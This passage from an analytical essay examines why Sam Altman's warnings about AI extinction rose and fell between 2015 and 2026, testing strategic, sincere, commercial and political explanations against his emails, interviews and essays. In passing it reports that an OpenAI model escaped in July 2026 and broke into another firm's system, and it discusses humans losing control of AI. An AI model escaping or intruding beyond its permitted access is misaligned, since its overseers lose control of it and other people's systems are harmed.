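The wake-up call did not immediately make him gloomy. In August he complained that the AI field had talked about extinction and lost jobs without explaining the benefits. This complaint fits poorly with his own record, since he had helped make extinction a public topic in 2015 and 2023 and had spent most of four essays explaining the benefits.

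His tone changed in September, the week an Anthropic employee publicly accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Altman told *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief on 11 September that he thought no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He called OpenAI's planned public share sale "ill-timed" given the safety concerns, and said it would not happen before 2027. He also alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down while safety research caught up. Shontell gave Elon Musk's estimate of the odds of doom (10% to 20%) and Dario Amodei's (10% to 25%), but none from Altman.

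Altman also said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless the company could make a credible case that people could control and monitor the model and that it was aligned with their intentions, Fortune reported. The company had already paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. He wanted common standards among the laboratories and cooperation on safety between the United States and China. This position was firmer than the one he took before the Senate in 2023, when he saw no reason yet to hold back OpenAI's next model.

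By 14 September he had also written a post on X about "two ways AI progress could go very badly", which Scribner (2026) described in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. In the first, humans lose control of AI. Altman called this "unacceptable" and wrote that "we are unapologetically on Team Humanity". He said safety and alignment techniques had to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities". In the second, one person, company or country uses AI to gain enormous power and impose its worldview on everyone else. Altman said avoiding both meant following a "narrow middle path".

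These are the two steps of *The Gentle Singularity* restated as warnings. In June 2025 Altman wanted to solve alignment and then keep superintelligence from being too concentrated, and in September 2026 he warned of what happens if people fail at either. He had paired these concerns since at least February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. So his position had changed less than the way he presented it. The steps had appeared near the end of a cheerful essay, while the warning took up the whole post.

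Even so, losing control of AI would not necessarily mean extinction. An AI that people cannot stop might kill them, as Altman argued in 2015, but it might also rule or ignore them. Scribner described the two dangers as immense threats to humanity, whereas the words quoted from Altman are "very badly" and, of concentrated power, "extremely dystopian", which implies that people survive. The September post is consistent with the odds he gave in July, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and loss of control quite likely could have written all of it.

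In October he spoke of accepting "some bad things", which could mean anything from lost jobs to a disaster. On 30 November OpenAI published a post asking for limits on superintelligence. This company statement is weaker evidence of Altman's personal views than the September post or the interview. In May 2023 he and his co-founders had already suggested a limit on the growth of capabilities, but he didn't press that idea in any of the four essays.

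## Strategy, conviction, money or politics: the explanations tested

Commentators usually explain Altman's changes of emphasis in one of four ways. Some think he warned of extinction when it helped him and stopped when it didn't. Others think he changed his mind, softened his language to raise money and sell products, or followed the political mood. These explanations can overlap, but each on its own implies a different pattern.

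| Explanation | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Warnings aimed at people he wants to recruit, above all Musk | Warnings that bring publicity or favourable rules | Silence once warnings stop helping | Warnings only if they help again |
| Conviction | Sincere alarm | Less alarm as releases go well | Calm, with reasons for it | Alarm again if something goes wrong |
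| Commercial pressure | Freedom to warn, with no company to protect | Softer language as investment grows | Optimism for investors and customers | Optimism ahead of a share sale |
| Politics | Little effect | Warnings while senators welcome them | Silence under a government that wants speed | Warnings once officials worry again |

### Strategy

Musk makes the harshest accusation. His *Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024) alleged that Altman "feigned altruism" and pretended to share Musk's fears to get free start-up capital and recruit leading scientists. It called the promise of a safe, open non-profit "the hook for Altman's long con".

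The lawyers' own dates don't fit the simplest version of this story well. By their account, Altman first approached Musk in early March 2015, when he asked him to help draft an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. Altman had already published his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity on 25 February. He could still have written it with Musk in mind, since Musk's fears were well known, but he took up the subject before the courtship the lawyers describe.

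*Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Internal Tech Emails' collection drawn from court records, includes the emails from that spring. On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

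Altman did not mention extinction in this email, which is odd if he was preying on Musk's fear of it. He appealed to Musk's dislike of Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before despite Musk's attempt to stop the sale. In a longer proposal on 24 June, he did write that "safety should be a first-class requirement", as Toberoff and Parkkinen quote him. Both emails are sales pitches, but they are consistent with his blog posts, in which he had asked for regulation and hoped that a good AI might stop a bad one.

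An email from September 2017 is more damaging to Altman, because it came from colleagues who wanted to keep working with him. During negotiations over who would control OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" They also praised him for standing his ground when Musk wanted control. They doubted his reasons for wanting the job, which is different from doubting that he feared AI.

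The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether Altman had feigned his fears. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She dismissed claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal.

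Recruiting Musk cannot explain the warnings of 2023, because Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. Sceptics suggest other motives for those warnings. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, the business analyst Ben Thompson told Altman that he had seen the calls for regulation as an attempt to "pull up the ladder" on competitors. Altman answered that most of the rules he had wanted covered only the most advanced models, and "would have hit us and Google and a tiny number of other people". This answers the charge only in part, because such rules would spare small start-ups but could still deter a company that hoped to catch up with the leaders.

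Some critics wondered whether OpenAI was seeking publicity even before ChatGPT. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recalled that they questioned whether it was a stunt when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, citing the danger of misuse. Altman told Thompson that he regretted some of the language and could see why people had called it "hype and fear-mongering", but that this was "truly not the intention".

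In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely examined a broader version of the charge, that talk of extinction is a Big Tech conspiracy to hype products and put off regulation. He reasoned that if this were true, the heads of the biggest technology companies would be the strongest promoters of the idea, but most of them dismissed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it overhyped. Musk was the only current Big Tech leader Lovely could find who said outright that AI might end humanity. Lovely guessed that Altman believed his warnings in 2015, when Bostrom's book was new.

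This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy but weaker evidence about Altman's motives. A young lab needs the attention and recruits that Microsoft and Meta already have, so it might gain from warnings that would only alarm those companies' customers. Lovely himself thinks OpenAI has benefited most from hype about danger.

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, concerns his character more than any one statement. OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, compiled memos that in the reporters' words amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei both later founded rival companies. The description of a podcast with the reporters, *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman's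 Trust Problem*, mentions Altman's "talent for telling different audiences different things". That fits the summer of 2025, when he published a reassuring essay in June and described three "scary categories" to bankers in July.

The strategic explanation doesn't fit the Senate hearing of 2023. If Altman was using fear of extinction to win a licensing scheme, the senators were the best audience he ever had, yet he passed up two direct invitations to talk about extinction. More broadly, a clever enough strategist could have a reason for saying almost anything, so the explanation rules out very little unless somebody names the benefit in advance.

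### Conviction

Altman may have come to think that the danger was smaller or easier to manage. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives the fullest statement of this reasoning. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI systems would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. People who expect such a jump can only practice for it, by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a long series of ever more useful systems. On this view, developers could learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

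Someone who accepts this has less reason to fear what Altman feared in 2015, that progress would suddenly "go vertical" and leave no time to react. His later remarks also suggest that he had become less afraid. Lovely quotes an interview Altman gave shortly before the board fired him in November 2023, less than six months after he signed the CAIS statement. In it he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." On Fox News about a year later, an interviewer asked what would happen if the tool decided to take over. Altman replied that people were already good at working with institutions "vastly more capable than one person". This reply gives a reason, but a weak one, because institutions are made up of people, who need other people to stay alive, and a machine may not.

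In the Stratechery interview, Altman said it was fair to call OpenAI "too conservative in the past", but he still thought there could be big risks in the future. He expected things would probably be fine because "not that many people want to destroy the world." His main argument in 2015 had been that this could happen without any person or machine wanting it.

Someone can believe in gradual release and still warn about extinction. In a February 2023 post, Altman both set out iterative deployment and promised to treat the risks as existential. In its 2025 account, OpenAI similarly listed AI that might "undermine human control" and harms that ranged up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and conceded that using greater intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven". OpenAI was franker about the worst case than Altman was in the essays he published around the same time,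 so its change of theory cannot fully explain what he left out.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed the history in that account. The company had offered GPT-2 as an example of the old, overcautious approach. Brundage, who had worked on the release, said OpenAI had put the model out in stages and shared lessons at each one, as it does under what it now calls iterative deployment. He wrote that this caution did not depend on expecting a sudden jump. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to slow a release. Nolan also quoted Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said gradual release works best when each model differs only a little from the last, and doubted that this would hold for OpenAI.

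OpenAI seems to have adjusted its wording. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a version that calls the old caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, which is a little more dismissive than "outsized".

Mowshowitz had made a sharper complaint about *Three Observations* the month before, objecting that Altman did not acknowledge a possible loss of control or any other existential risk, "Not even to dismiss it, let alone argue against it". People who change their minds about a danger this serious can usually explain why, and Altman didn't in that essay. Mowshowitz concluded that Altman was only pretending not to understand the danger. The evidence doesn't establish that, since the essay was about economics and Altman had given a reason for calm on television a few months earlier. But Altman has never published a reply to his own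 2015 argument.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, thinks Altman's convictions are stranger than his warnings or reassurances suggest. In *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (Truthdig, 2026), Torres calls him a "pro-extinctionist", someone who wants humanity to give way to a successor. Torres relies on Altman's *The Merge* and on a 2016 interview in which Altman described uploading human brains to the cloud as the "full-on-crazy version" of a merger and said he would love it. In 2018 Altman signed up with Nectome, a start-up, to have his brain digitized when he dies. Torres argues that digital people would be a different species, so even Altman's best case would end *Homo sapiens*.

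How far this succeeds depends on what counts as extinction. If people chose to become digital and survived the change, that would not be the death of all humans that Altman warned of in 2015. Torres stretches some of the quotations. Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that he wanted people to "crazy uplevel", which need not mean living without a body. In *The Merge* he said a merger could also take the form of close friendship with a chatbot, and he presented humans fading away as the alternative to merging. In any case, he held these views by 2017, so they can't explain why he warned loudly in 2023 and hardly at all in 2024.

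Conviction explains Altman's statements in 2026 better than those in 2023. He called the escape of an OpenAI model in July 2026 the company's biggest wake-up call, and his firmest warnings followed in September. Someone who trusts experience would be expected to warn more firmly after a bad one. The fit is imperfect, because between the escape and those warnings he complained that his field had talked too much about extinction.

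### Money

OpenAI's founders gave it an unusual structure because they thought AI might be unusually dangerous. Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, described a non-profit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety above the company's success. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, WMOT reported, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. Musk's lawyers put the company's value at $100 billion in August 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue profit but must also consider a stated public purpose. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and moving towards a share sale, according to the Associated Press (2026).

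Lovely thinks these pressures explain most of the change. As the AI companies grew, their leaders had to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators, and they no longer needed doomsday fears to attract money or engineers. He notes that Amodei also took a more optimistic tone in October 2024, in a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go. If two rivals with different temperaments changed their emphasis within weeks of each other, a shared cause is more likely than a personal change of mind.

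The company had also lost many of the people most likely to object. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team responsible for the long-term risks of superintelligence, left in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. In August, the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who worked on long-term risks had left. Nolan reported all of this, and OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment. *The Intelligence Age* appeared in September. These reports are better evidence than any essay because they concern how OpenAI used its staff and computers.

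The most explicit link between tone and sales comes from Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer. In an April 2026 memo quoted by Platformer, she told employees that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", restriction and the belief that a small elite should control AI. She added, "Our positive message will win over time." So at least one senior executive regarded optimism as a competitive advantage. But Altman did not write the memo, and it came ten months after the last of his four essays. It also fits poorly with the sales figures. Anthropic's latest reported annualized revenue was $30 billion, against $25 billion for OpenAI. Dresser thought Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by $8 billion, but even if she was right, frightening talk had not driven customers away.

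Commercial pressure also fails to explain why Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, the year OpenAI made a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. It does not explain his remarks in September 2026 either, when he told Shontell that he would stand up to his investors if he had to stop development, and that a share sale would be ill-timed. A chief executive who cared only about money would be unlikely to volunteer this before one of the largest share sales in history.

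The delay deserves more weight than the promise about investors, which requires no sacrifice until somebody tests it. By delaying, OpenAI gave up the chance to sell shares in 2026, and anyone can check whether it sells them in 2027. But a company whose model had just broken into another firm's system might have struggled to get a good price for its shares anyway. Altman could have said the same things to reassure investors about safety or because he cared about it.

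### Politics

In 2023 Altman asked senators for a licensing agency and tests before release. He came close to reversing that position in May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

He had partly explained this change two months earlier in the Stratechery interview. He still thought safety testing for the most advanced models was good policy, but "most of the world does not think that's good policy", and he no longer expected to get it. He found this "a little bit scary" and said OpenAI would "play on the field in front of us". He also thought it would be "very, very good" if the federal government kept states from passing their own conflicting rules. This evidence suggests that he changed his request because he thought he would lose, and that his stated view of the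 danger changed less.

The election of Donald Trump had changed much of that field. Lovely reports that JD Vance, who became vice president in January 2025, and Senator Ted Cruz had both promoted versions of the theory that warnings about extinction serve Big Tech. Cruz chaired the committee that heard Altman testify that May. OpenAI was also asking the new administration for help against Chinese competition, which is harder to do while warning that AI may kill everyone. It supported export controls and worried about companies building on free models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

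But the election cannot have started the change, because Altman published *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024, before the vote. State politics fits that date better, because OpenAI had been lobbying that year against SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have set safety standards for the most advanced AI. Casey Newton of Platformer lists other cases. During the debate over SB 53, a California transparency bill, OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of an advocate at a non-profit, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing such groups. It lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

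OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the 2023 proposals. Altman had always said he wanted rules only for the leading models, and the bill was aimed at those models. A company can oppose a badly written bill and still want regulation, but OpenAI's opposition fits better with the view that it supported regulation more readily when no actual bill was being considered.

Public opinion was another reason for Altman to sound calm. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), the economics writer James Pethokoukis called the June 2025 essay a "strategically-timed counternarrative". Amodei had just warned of 20% unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Pethokoukis thought Altman was trying to make radical change feel inevitable and digestible. He was guessing that Altman had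 seen the survey, but the essay's title alone makes his reading plausible.

Newton thinks Altman helped create the alarm that he later tried to calm. When Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after the attack on his home in April 2026, Newton pointed out that he and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Altman had compared his work to the Manhattan Project on a podcast as recently as 2025, and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking, "what have we done?" Newton argued that if the public had begun to believe the executives, people could be expected to "(non-violently) freak out", and the companies should stop fighting the laws people wanted. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, did not think the warnings were fake, but he objected that Altman wanted democratic oversight in principle and resisted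 it in practice.

Altman has not responded to public hostility with a single tone. In June 2025 it seems to have made him more reassuring, but by September 2026, when the public was angrier, he was warning again. The difference was that officials were now worried too. On the day *Fortune* published Shontell's interview, it also ran an article with a headline about Washington finally discovering that it cares about AI safety. Political mood fits the dates of 2023, 2025 and 2026 fairly well, but it explains little about 2015, when Altman called for regulation that almost nobody in government was considering.

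### Why the explanations are hard to separate

In the 2017 email that put questions to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions". They said this was why they had not pressed their worry that one man might end up controlling AGI, though both cared a great deal about that danger. They told Altman and Musk that they had realized the mistake only the day before.

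Altman's emphasis could have changed in the same way without his lying to anyone. It is easier to believe that releasing AI makes it safer when each release also brings in revenue, the colleagues who disagree have resigned, and the government wants more releases. Money and politics would then be causes of his conviction rather than alternative explanations. To tell these explanations apart, one would need occasions when warning about extinction went against his interests, and there are few of those before September 2026.
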